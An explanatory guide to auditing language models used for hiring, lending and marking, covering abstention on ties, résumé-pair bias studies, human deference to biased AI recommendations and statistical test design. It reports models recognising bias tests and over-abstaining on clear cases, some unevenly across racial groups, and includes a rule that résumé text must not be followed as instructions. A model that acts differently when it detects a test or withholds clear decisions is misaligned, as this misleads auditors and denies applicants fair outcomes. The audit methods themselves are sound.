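The reviewer in the payroll example changed one entry from "not met" to "unclear" and invited the applicant to take a test. An employer can ask a model to withhold judgment too when the evidence is insufficient, but someone then has to know why it did so, because a tie between two applicants calls for a different next step than a résumé with a missing date.

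### Four reasons not to pick a winner

Suppose two payroll applicants both hold the bookkeeping certificate and have two years' experience. The model has all the information it needs, and the evidence shows no relevant difference, so it should report a tie. The employer can interview both or draw lots, which at least gives each the same chance.

Another applicant lists a payroll job without dates. The dates exist, but the model doesn't have them. It should say they are missing, judge the other requirements and leave the payroll requirement open. Ranking her equal to or below the other two would be a guess.

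No document would settle which applicant is the most honest, so asking for more documents only postpones the problem. The model should decline to judge character and offer to answer a narrower question, such as whether the dates in a résumé match those in a reference.

Other requests are off limits no matter how good the evidence is. For example, Anthropic's usage policy bans secretly rating people for trustworthiness, and EU law bans most attempts to infer employees' emotions. The model should decline the prohibited part of the request, give the reason in a sentence and do the permitted work that remains.

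The table applies this to the four requests from the beginning.

| Request | Judge | Leave open if missing | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank four payroll applicants | The stated requirements, with ties allowed | Dates, certificates | Who is most honest |
| Recommend approving or refusing a loan | Income, debts and repayment history | A month of bank statements | The borrower's character |
| Mark an essay out of 20 | Everything in the marking scheme | A page that the scanner cut off | The pupil's intelligence |
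| Choose Helen or Robert for the holiday fund | Ways to protect the money | How each has handled shared money before | Which of them is more trustworthy |

Claude might rank the applicant who knows the payroll program first and two others joint second, and leave the fourth unranked until she supplies her dates. It should nearly always give the essay a mark, because everything the marking scheme covers is on the page. The loan recommendation becomes a forbidden use if the lender wants Claude to approve borrowers with nobody reviewing the result, although Claude may still check the arithmetic.

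Helen and Robert's case changes if the user knows something relevant. If the user reports that Robert kept the change from the last two office collections, the model can say that this, if true, is a reason to give Helen the fund. That judgment is about conduct and a particular task, and the user can check the story with colleagues.

When the model's choice between two applicants changes with the order of their résumés, the recruiter can compare their completed checklists to see whether they are tied. If the checklists match, the applicants are equal on the stated requirements. If each applicant meets a requirement the other doesn't, a person has to decide which matters more for the job, because the model has not given a stable answer.

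### Can models recognise a tie?

Castleman and colleagues tested this with résumés built so that the right answer was known. They used 186 job advertisements from the recruitment site Greenhouse, mostly for technology jobs, and another 30 for nurse practitioners, wind turbine technicians and financial analysts. For each job, a language model wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. Removing one to three required qualifications produced a weaker résumé, and adding one to three preferred qualifications produced a stronger one.

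For the equal pairs, a model reworded the base résumé, kept its qualifications and attached different signals of race and sex. Some signals were only names, while others stated the group outright, such as an award from an association of Black professionals. The researchers produced the résumés with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to limit the influence of either model. They built 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones and randomised the order within each pair.

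Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of résumés and either chose one or abstained. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest criterion validity, picking the better résumé in 96% of unequal pairs. When the résumés differed by only one qualification, it picked the better one 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini did so 50% and 59% of the time.

The table gives the results for two occupations. An ideal model would score 100% in every column.

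| Model | Picked the better: software engineer | Picked the better: nurse | Abstained on equal pairs: software engineer | Abstained on equal pairs: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 90% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 86% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 84% | 37% | 61% |
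| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 74% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 59% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 18% | 23% |

An employer that looked at only equal pairs or only unequal pairs would misjudge both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma. Llama looks excellent on equal pairs, but it was reluctant to choose at all, and also abstained on 26% of the unequal pairs for software engineers and 40% of those for nurses. Gemma had the opposite problem with software engineers. It nearly always found the better one in unequal pairs, but it also picked a winner in almost two thirds of the equal pairs.

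#### Wrongful abstentions

When models failed to pick the better résumé, it was usually because they abstained, which accounted for 93% of these errors for the median model. Claude Sonnet 4 made an error in about 4% of unequal pairs but chose the weaker résumé in only 7% of those errors, or roughly three in 1,000 unequal pairs. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker résumé in 65% of its errors.

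Some of the abstentions that count as errors look defensible. One advertisement asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". The stronger résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard, the weaker one listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. If both applicants had the practical experience, they met this requirement equally. In another pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained. Ignoring that sentence seems sensible, since anyone can write it.

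Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of résumés adapted from real ones posted on Reddit. When one résumé in a pair was better, the models picked it 9 percentage points less often on average than they did with the invented software résumés. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 57% of these unequal pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 8%.

The wording of the request also mattered. When a person rephrased it, Gemma's abstentions on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, but its success on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%. When a language model rephrased it, Claude Sonnet 4's abstentions on equal pairs fell from 95% to 72%, while its success on unequal pairs stayed at 97%. An employer that edits its instructions therefore has to repeat both tests.

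#### Taking away the option to abstain

When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, several favored some groups over others and picked white men least often. GPT-5 picked each group at close to the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger résumé but still showed gaps. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed.

Letting a model abstain can reduce the number of decisions affected by a gender preference, but only if the model uses the option. When an equally qualified man and woman applied for nursing jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each of them 1% of the time and abstained on the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash could also abstain, but it chose the woman in 31% of pairs and the man in 17%.

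The models also showed preferences more often when the résumés stated race and sex. When names were the only signal, the models chose members of each group over an equally qualified candidate in 10% to 12% of pairs. When awards and memberships stated race and sex explicitly, the rate was 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the other groups.

The wording differed within these pairs, so they were less artificial than the identical applications that Vohra and Ravikiran's models always ranked as tied. But the qualifications in each pair were still the same, which is rare among real competing applicants.

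### When the file is too thin

A model may recognise that two résumés are equal yet fail to notice that it lacks the evidence to judge either. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) studied this problem in automated job interviews, but its reference judgments came mostly from AI-assisted annotation, and no occupational experts settled them. Models from the same family wrote both the interview answers and most of the reference annotations. The paper treats agreement with those references as consistency with a procedure, not as proof that an assessment is correct.

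The checklist test by Roy and colleagues is more worrying because models often failed to detect missing requirements. A model that hasn't detected a missing certificate cannot abstain because of it. Requiring the model to supply a quotation for every requirement it marks "met" is therefore better protection than telling it to abstain when unsure.

Questions about character can lead to a different error, where the model attributes a trait to someone without any support in the text. The older experiments on explanations, such as the one with the two conference speakers, contained several examples. A user can test for this by describing Helen and Robert in ways that have nothing to do with money, asking who is more trustworthy, then swapping the names and asking again. Any answer that names one of them is unsupported, even if the model names each equally often.

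The test needs a second version in which the evidence is relevant, such as Robert's record with the office collections. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing every question about people.

### What abstaining can hide or cost

A model can treat groups unequally by abstaining more often for one than for another. Suppose it compares 100 pairs in which a man is better qualified and 100 in which a woman is. It picks the man in 90 of the first set and the woman in 70 of the second, and abstains on the rest. It never picks the weaker applicant, but it denies 20 more women than men a win they deserved. Claude 3 Opus did something similar in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, where it gave no answer for far more Black than white applicants.

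Castleman and colleagues checked for this by counting an abstention as an error whenever one applicant was better, regardless of group. They judged the error rates to be similar across groups. This is weak reassurance, because their detailed figures run from 39% to 46%, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower error rates elsewhere in the study. They also cite earlier research in which abstention had mixed effects on fairness. An employer should count abstentions separately for each group, using pairs where one applicant is better, because abstaining does harm in those cases.

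Another objection is that abstaining passes the choice to somebody less careful, such as a manager who has ten minutes and takes the first name on the list. This is a serious problem with a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which would abstain on more than half of its clear comparisons of real résumés. But forcing the model to answer doesn't produce a careful decision either. Some of the justifications that Castleman and colleagues read for choices between equal applicants described the qualifications as equal and then cited "better formatting", although the résumés had similar formatting. A manager who reads such a justification may not realize that the choice was arbitrary, which would be obvious after drawing lots.

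Abstention can also deny people legitimate help. The user with the holiday fund has to give it to somebody, and a flat refusal doesn't help them choose. A model that declines to compare the two colleagues' characters can still suggest safeguards or ask whether either has looked after shared money before. A model can also abstain on ties without refusing to help a recruiter with clear cases, as the best models in the table show. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99% of the equal software pairs and on 6% of the unequal ones.

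Castleman and colleagues conclude that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job, whereas a needless review only takes up the employer's time. This holds only if the employer reviews the cases the model returns. If the employer's software denies interviews to applicants without a decision, abstaining on a qualified applicant has the same effect as rejecting them.

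### How far people follow a biased recommendation

Ties, open questions and caveats all leave part of the judgment to a person, so their value depends on what that person does. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with a résumé-screening experiment on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

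Two of the five applicants were white men, and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and memberships signalled each man's group, and the researchers had selected work histories that other people rated as similarly good. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation, to check whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided it had to choose three of the four qualified men, so one group always got two places and the other got one. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the white men got two.

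Participants chose once without help and three more times with recommendations that the researchers had scripted to look like an AI system's. One set was balanced, another moderately favoured one group, and the last recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The rates in the moderate set came from a simulation with real embedding models.

The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured the white men.

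| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately for the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always for white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always for the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

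People's choices were statistically indistinguishable from moderately biased recommendations. They also mostly followed extremely biased ones, though slightly less closely. Neither the group the white men competed with nor participants' hiring experience made a clear difference. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), which includes a hiring experiment with 570 people, reports that AI also passes on a bias for attractive faces.

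The result reflects less badly on the participants because the four men were about equally qualified, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse applicant. The unqualified man was never recommended, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed a bad recommendation.

No one could have detected the bias from one list, either. A fair system that recommended two of four equal applicants at random would pick both white men one time in six. Five such lists in a row would happen by chance only once in 7,776 times, but each participant saw only one. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time is in much the same position.

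Most participants were not professional recruiters, and some were careless. They chose the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), and the researchers excluded those trials. Still, under the time limit, participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé, which Wilson and colleagues consider realistic. Close cases are also the ones that employers most want a human reviewer to settle.

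#### What reduced the effect?

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. The test, which employers often use in bias training, measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose Black and Hispanic men for high-paid jobs about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift was also in which groups people chose for which jobs, so it doesn't show that the test made them follow the AI less.

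Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of them. Extreme recommendations that matched the stereotype of white men in high-paid jobs and other men in low-paid ones changed these participants' choices by only 4 points on average, but extreme recommendations against the stereotype changed them by 49 points. People may be better at resisting a bias they have learned to expect.

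### General and specific caveats

A caveat is more useful when it names a specific problem with the evidence about one person. Suppose a model ranks four payroll applicants and notes that one résumé gives no dates for a job. The recruiter can confirm this in seconds and knows what to ask the applicant. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all four, so it gives the recruiter no reason to change the ranking.

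The results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that a general disclaimer would do little, though the study didn't test any. Such a warning works, if at all, by lowering the reader's opinion of the advice. But participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices by about 45 points when the recommendations always favoured the other group for high-paid jobs. They rated the recommendations after choosing, so this doesn't prove what a warning beforehand would have done.

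Information about a particular fault looks more promising. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness improved people's decisions in simulated parole cases. In the law school test mentioned earlier, explanations helped readers catch wrong answers when the question contained everything they needed to check them. Readers can likewise check a caveat about a missing date using the information in front of them.

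When a model adds a caveat, it should also show how much depends on it. Suppose a borrower's debt payments take 39% of income, the lender's limit is 43%, and the file contains only one month's payslip. A useful caveat would be that if a tenth of that month's pay was overtime that won't recur, the payments would take 43.3% of income and exceed the limit. This is more useful than "income may vary", which is true of almost everyone. The loan officer can then ask for two more payslips.

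The choice between a caveat and abstention depends on whether the missing fact could plausibly change the verdict. If the payroll applicant also has a dated payroll job that lasted three years, she meets the two-year requirement whatever the missing dates are. If the dated job lasted 22 months, she needs only two more months from the undated one, so "probably met" with a caveat is reasonable. If the undated job is her only one, the result should be "unclear", because any verdict would be a guess, even with a caveat.

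The same reasoning rules out a hedged answer about Helen and Robert. The model should not name either of them, because its information is limited. A user who reads "Robert seems slightly more trustworthy, though I have limited information" may remember only the name.

A model's stated uncertainty can be more useful when software acts on it. Toles and colleagues, for example, discarded the less confident flags on bank statements. An employer could similarly send every "unclear" answer to a reviewer and block a rejection until she resolves it. The employer could do the same when a score range includes the cutoff.

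### When human review is a safeguard

The developers' policies and EU law rely on human review for many high-stakes decisions. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan argue that rules requiring such review aren't enough, because people can't adequately identify bias in what the AI gives them.

The evidence supports a division of labour. A reviewer can correct a mistake that is visible in one file, such as a career break cited as proof of inaccuracy, and can get a missing certificate with a phone call. But a preference that appears only across hundreds of files has to be found by counting, because even a conscientious reviewer can't see it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Caliskan makes the related point that responsibility shouldn't fall only on the people who use these systems.

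Employers can make the reviewer's judgment more independent by having her decide before she sees the model's verdict. A reviewer who starts from a ranking has to find a reason to depart from it, and participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed no clear racial preference when they had no recommendations. The experiment didn't have participants judge applicants first and then see recommendations for the same applicants. Deciding first also takes longer, so an employer might reserve it for close cases and a random sample of the rest.

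It also helps to measure what human review changes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could check an AI system's list of candidates or skip it. The study looked separately at the AI's list, the recruiters' assessments of that list and the candidates they added through their own searches. An employer that records the same stages can find out whether its reviewers narrow a gap, widen it or leave it unchanged.

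Applicants care a great deal about having a person involved. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked job seekers to choose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if AI made suggestions and a person decided than if AI decided alone. The right to appeal, the right to opt out and a bias audit each had a smaller effect. The audit had the smallest, even though it can detect the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues' participants passed on.

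The job seekers valued a process almost as much when AI screened the applications first and a person made the final decision, a gain of 25.7 points. The difference is much larger for an applicant the AI screens out, because a human reviewer may never see the application. An employer that screens this way should add a random sample of rejected applications to the reviewers' pile without marking them. If one in 20 of the model's rejections is wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly rejected application.

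## Testing the whole system before deployment

An employer can find many of a system's mistakes before deployment by putting old applications through the finished system. Checking a sample of rejected applications once the system is running can also expose mistakes, but by then people have missed interviews because of them. Testing the model alone is not enough, because a change to the instructions, the answer form or the screening rules can alter the results as much as a new model can. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness as a property of the whole configuration.

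Suppose a company with a personnel team of three hires payroll clerks. It gets about 400 applications a year, half of them from men, and has kept 1,600 old ones. In its planned system, a model checks each application against three requirements, using a separate request for each requirement. It marks the requirement "met", "not met" or "unclear" and quotes the résumé. Software advances anyone who meets all three and sends everyone else to a reviewer. If more people advance than the company can interview, the model compares them two at a time on the advantages listed in the advertisement, such as knowledge of a payroll program, and may declare a tie. In this first version, the résumés still include the applicants' names.

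### Freezing the system and setting the pass marks

The team records the dated model version, the complete instructions, the temperature, the answer format, the software that extracts text from uploaded files, and the rule that turns marks into a decision. None of these may change during the test. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily this went wrong in a small pilot on invented patients. When a model declined a request, the researchers sent it again with a note about where the cases came from, but only one version of the patients got the note. They then had to throw out two results that had looked like possible bias, because the difference in wording could have caused them.

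The test should also use the same temperature the company will use. Suppose a model gives its decision in a single token and, at a temperature of 1, would advance an applicant 52% of the time under one name and 48% under another. At a temperature of zero, that small difference would lead the model to always advance the applicant under the first name and never under the second.

The system must treat any text an applicant writes, including a résumé, as evidence and must not follow instructions in it.

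The team then writes down its pass marks before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to call whatever it got acceptable. The marks below are one company's judgment, and a hospital or a bank might want stricter ones.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | 200 applications with one requirement deleted | Not marked "met" in at least 95% |
| Missing fact | 100 applications with the dates of a job removed | Marked "unclear" in at least 95% |
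| Better applicant | 200 pairs, each in both orders | Better one wins both times in at least 90% |
| Equal applicants | 200 pairs, each in both orders | Tie both times in at least 90% |
| Changed name | 400 applications, each under two names | Gap shown to be below 3 percentage points |
| Unchanged rerun | The same 800 copies | Decision changes in at most 10% |
| Reworded instructions | 400 of those copies | At most 2 points more changes than in reruns |
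| Reasons | 100 completed checklists | At least 95 meet a written standard |

This comes to about 7,700 requests. They would cost about $32 at the average price in Sunkavalli's grading audit (around 0.4 cents each), so most of the expense is the team's time.

A model that makes no mistakes on 100 test files could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Testers need about 300 files without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

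### Building the applications

To create a pair with a better applicant, the team can follow Castleman and colleagues and add one listed advantage to an application that already meets the requirements. To create an equal pair, it rewords an application without changing the qualifications. Someone who has done the job should then confirm, without seeing the model's answers, which applicant is better or that neither is.

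The old applications should include some from people who were plainly unsuitable. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out that a test containing only qualified people can reveal unfair rejections but not unfair promotions. They also recommend that if a model writes the test résumés, a model from a different family should judge them. Otherwise self-preference could distort the result.

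For the name test, the team makes two copies of each application, one with a woman's first name and one with a man's. It uses 20 names of each kind, since an effect found with only Emily and Greg might come from those particular names rather than from gender. It also has to neutralise details that contradict the new name, such as membership of a women's hockey club. Equal treatment in the test is evidence of fairness only if the model can identify which group a name belongs to. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking the models to report each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

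Testers can also replace one woman's name with another as a control. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses random word changes of the same length as its control, 20 for each case. If small edits like these change as many decisions as changing the gender does, gender may not be the cause.

#### Giving both groups the same applications

When every application appears once under each kind of name, the sets of applications being compared can't differ in quality. Testing only some of the combinations saves money but can upset this balance. Vohra and Ravikiran caught such a mistake in their own reworded test. Their schedule assigned names in a repeating pattern whose length shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application kept getting names from the same few groups. They fixed it by giving every application an equal number of names from each group.

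The team can check for this with a small table that shows, for each group, the average score its applications got before anyone changed the names. If the averages differ, the groups have received different applications.

#### Keeping the test from looking like a test

The two copies of an application should never appear in the same request. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested mostly recognised groups of identical applications as bias tests. But when asked an open-ended question about requests containing a single application, the models never described them as bias tests. A checklist for one applicant at a time is therefore hard to recognise as a test, provided that the request matches the one used in deployment and that nothing in it, including the file name, mentions an audit.

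When a test compares two applicants, their applications should differ in ordinary ways, such as employers, hobbies and layout, even if their qualifications are equal. The team can then show the model a few of its test requests in new conversations and ask what each was for. The team should not offer "a bias test" as a possible answer, because models tend to pick it.

### 240 women's names and 224 men's

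Suppose the team runs the name test and gets these results for its 400 applications.

| | Advances with a man's name | Doesn't advance with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Advances with a woman's name | 210 | 30 |
| Doesn't advance with a woman's name | 14 | 146 |

The system advances 240 applications (60%) with women's names and 224 (56%) with men's names. The *adverse impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 56 ÷ 60 = 0.93. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio of 0.80 or lower as a warning sign, so this system passes comfortably.

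McNemar's test ignores the 356 applications that got the same decision twice. If the name made no difference, the remaining 44 should split about evenly between those that advanced only as a woman's and those that advanced only as a man's. With *b* for the larger count and *c* for the smaller, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)² ÷ 44 = 5.8

This value corresponds to a *p* of about 0.02. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about 2 of every 100 tests. The name therefore probably makes a difference.

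The two measures give different results because the ratio describes how large the gap is compared with the higher rate, while McNemar's test is used to check whether the gap could be due to chance. McNemar's test can detect a small gap because it compares the two copies of each application. A test that treated the copies as 800 unrelated applicants would give a *p* of about 0.25 and miss the difference. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring by language models, explains that such a test is wrong for paired results because everything else was held fixed in order to pair them.

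The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the system is. The same four-point gap gives a ratio of 0.93 when the selection rates are 60% and 56%, but 0.60 when they are 10% and 6%. In Gaebler and colleagues' analysis of real applicants, which group did better depended on the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score of 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants got at least a 4 more often. These estimates were imprecise, and the researchers point out that a ratio calculated from real applicants can't separate bias from differences in qualifications.

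*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) similarly concludes that changing an applicant's details reveals individual biased decisions that the ratio does not. The researchers trained the screening systems themselves, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to commercial products.

### How many decisions would have changed anyway?

The team also reruns all 800 copies without changing anything. The decision changes for 35 of the 400 women's copies and 37 of the 400 men's, an average of 9%. When the team changed the name, 44 of 400 decisions changed, or 11%. Most of those 44 would probably have changed even with the same name, so the team can't tell any particular applicant that the name was the reason.

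It might seem to follow that the name hardly matters, since 11% is so close to 9%. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. For one applicant, the expected rate of changed decisions is

average of the two rerun rates + (difference in the chance of advancing)²

Counting how often a changed name changes the decision can almost entirely miss a ten-point disadvantage. Suppose an applicant advances 60% of the time under a man's name and 70% under a woman's. Two runs under the man's name disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two under the woman's name disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 45%. If there is one run under each name, they disagree 46% of the time, so changing the name adds only one percentage point (0.1²).

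If the name on an application has no effect, random variation is as likely to favour the copy with a man's name as the copy with a woman's. McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, therefore remains valid even if the team runs each copy only once. The test can still miss a name effect that helps some applicants and hurts just as many others. To find that, the team would have to run each copy many times.

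A company has to measure its own baseline because baselines measured elsewhere are a poor guide. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main study, which used 16 invented patients, six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when nothing had changed. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug. The model was given no criteria for urging caution, so some of that variation may come from the vagueness of the question. A payroll requirement such as "good with figures" could be vague in the same way.

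The team should run the copies in random order. If it sent all the copies with women's names on Monday and all those with men's names on Friday, an unannounced change to the model on Wednesday would look like an effect of the names.

A large gap between two scores is easy to misread without a baseline. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, a surname they placed in the first group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Gaps like these will turn up in any large enough set of scores, and only reruns can show whether the name affected them.

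### Do four points matter?

A *p* of 0.02 is evidence of a gap but doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter. With 40,000 applications and the same share of changed decisions, a gap of 0.4 points would give the same statistic of 5.8.

The size of the gap and its uncertainty are more useful. For *n* pairs, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*, which here is 1.65 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. Among the company's 200 male applicants a year, the best estimate is that 8 fewer would advance, with a range of 2 to 14. These applicants would go to a reviewer instead of being rejected, so the harm depends on how carefully the reviewer reads their applications.

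A four-point gap would matter more if the system rejected people automatically or if thousands of employers used it. The effort needed to fix the gap matters too. This company can replace names with codes in an afternoon, so it has no good reason to tolerate even a one-point gap.

#### Showing that a gap is small

The system passes the name test only if testing shows that the gap is below 3 points. Failing to find a statistically significant gap is not enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to using a non-significant difference to claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original.

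An equivalence test deals with this by setting limits in advance, here 3 points in either direction. The system passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. A 90% interval corresponds to testing each limit at the 5% level. In the example, the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the system fails.

Suppose the 44 changed decisions had instead split 23 to 21. McNemar's test would show no significant difference, with a *p* of about 0.8. But the 90% interval would run from −2.2 to 3.2 points, so the system would still narrowly fail, because the team would have too few applications to rule out a gap.

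Whether a test finds equivalence depends heavily on the limits chosen. In *MisconceptDialogue*, 15 comparisons between tutoring conditions all counted as equivalent with a limit of 10 percentage points, but only a few nearly identical ones did with a limit of 5. A company that picks its limit after seeing the interval can pass almost any system.

#### How many applications?

The number of applications the team needs depends on the gap it wants to detect and on how often decisions change between copies. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with McNemar's test, the team needs roughly 7.85 × (share of changed decisions) ÷ (gap)² applications.

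| Gap to detect | 5% of decisions change | 11% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 250 | 540 | 980 |
| 3 points | 440 | 960 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,160 | 3,920 |

The payroll company was therefore a little lucky to find its four-point gap with 400 applications. If there were no gap, it would need about 1,050 applications to show that any gap is below 3 points.

The number in the table counts different applications, not requests. Running 40 applications ten times each gives a precise result for those 40, but it doesn't show how the system treats other people. A handful of files is also too few to estimate the share of changed decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues aimed for 25 changed decisions. Their estimate from four cases implied they would need 184 cases, and their later estimate from 16 cases implied 289.

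### Planting a difference to test the test

A spreadsheet error can hide a real disparity. The team can check for such errors by adding a known disparity to the data and seeing whether the analysis finds it.

The team can test its analysis on the unchanged reruns, because they can't contain a name effect. It labels one run of each application "A" and the other "B". In the B runs, it picks 16 of the advanced applications at random and changes them to "not advanced", which creates a gap of four points. The analysis should then show a gap of about four points, with B behind. If it shows no gap, or puts A behind, someone has mixed up the labels. Repeating this many times with different random choices also shows how sensitive the test is. With 400 applications, it would detect a four-point gap only about 60% of the time.

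This checks the arithmetic but not the model's part of the system. To check the model's part, the team can instruct the model in a copy of the system to accept weaker evidence from applicants with women's names, then run the name test again on that copy. Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in this way. If the test misses the planted bias, a clean result for the real system is weak evidence that the real system is unbiased.

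The planted difference should be about the size of the smallest gap that would matter, because an analysis can detect large differences and still miss small ones, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did.

### Thirty-six tests and two false alarms

The company may also want to test names from several ethnic groups, for each requirement and each kind of job. Suppose this takes 36 tests, each at the 5% level. If the names have no effect anywhere, an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 tests will still give a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%.

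The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each result needs a *p* below 0.0014. The gap between men's and women's names has a *p* of about 0.02, so it would not count as significant if it were just one of 36 results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a team reports as significant. The team sorts the 36 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. It finds the largest *p*-value that falls below its threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values as significant. The first five thresholds are 0.0014, 0.0028, 0.0042, 0.0056 and 0.0069. If the five smallest *p*-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004,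 0.016 and 0.03, only the first three of them pass.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real difference. A small team should therefore choose one or two main tests in advance, based on who applies and what earlier research has found, and use the rest to find things to check. If one of those other tests gives a suspicious result, the team can repeat it with fresh applications. It would be careless to dismiss the result because it failed a correction, or to announce it without applying one.

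A test can also indicate a problem when no candidate's group has been changed. Yashwant and colleagues tried their method on 100 invented candidates and nine ways of signalling a protected trait. One borderline result was for the neutral version of the applications, which contained no such signal. A team that had tested only the nine altered versions might have blamed the signals for a weakness in the ranking itself.

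### Reading the reasons

Nobody can judge 100 checklists consistently on instinct, so the team writes a standard of about half a page. For the payroll system, it could read:

- Every "met" has a quotation that appears in the résumé and supports the requirement.
- Every "not met" rests on evidence about that requirement, and a missing fact leads to "unclear" instead.
- Every "unclear" names the missing fact, so that the reviewer knows what to ask for.
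- Every caveat concerns this applicant and states which result it could change.
- No entry describes the applicant's character.

Two people read the same checklists separately, without seeing the names or knowing which copy they have, and then compare their marks. If they often disagree, the standard is too vague, and the team should fix it before blaming the model.

The team then counts how often the system returns "unclear" for men's and women's copies of the same application. Even if both groups are rejected equally often, one could have to send in extra documents more often. McNemar's test works here as well, with "unclear" in place of "advances".

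### Differences for essays and loans

A school can use most of the same procedure. A teacher weakens an essay by deleting a paragraph of evidence, and the mark should fall. McNemar's test applies only to whether an essay passes, so for marks the school averages the difference between the two copies of each essay. Suppose 400 essays score 0.2 marks lower on average when the request describes the pupil as coming from a poor area, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error is 1.6 ÷ √400 = 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36 marks. The penalty is real but small, and the school should check whether it pushes anyone below the pass mark. The school also needs anchor essays, because a model can treat every group alike and still mark all of them too harshly.

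A lender has to test the model's reasons as well as its decisions. In the earlier example, the model refused both versions in 200 pairs. It cited "other" only for the minority area in 30 of those pairs and only for the white area in 8. McNemar's statistic is (30 − 8)² ÷ 38 = 12.7, and *p* is about 0.0004. The result is still significant if the lender tests all nine standard reasons, since a Bonferroni correction would require a *p* below 0.0056. For written explanations, Van den Bulck and colleagues used a slightly more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 11.6 and leads to the same conclusion.

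The lender should analyse the pairs with different decisions separately, since comparing refusals leaves them out. It should also compare interest rates and loan amounts, using averages as the school does. Unlike the school, it will eventually learn whether the people it approved repaid their loans, though not whether those it refused would have.

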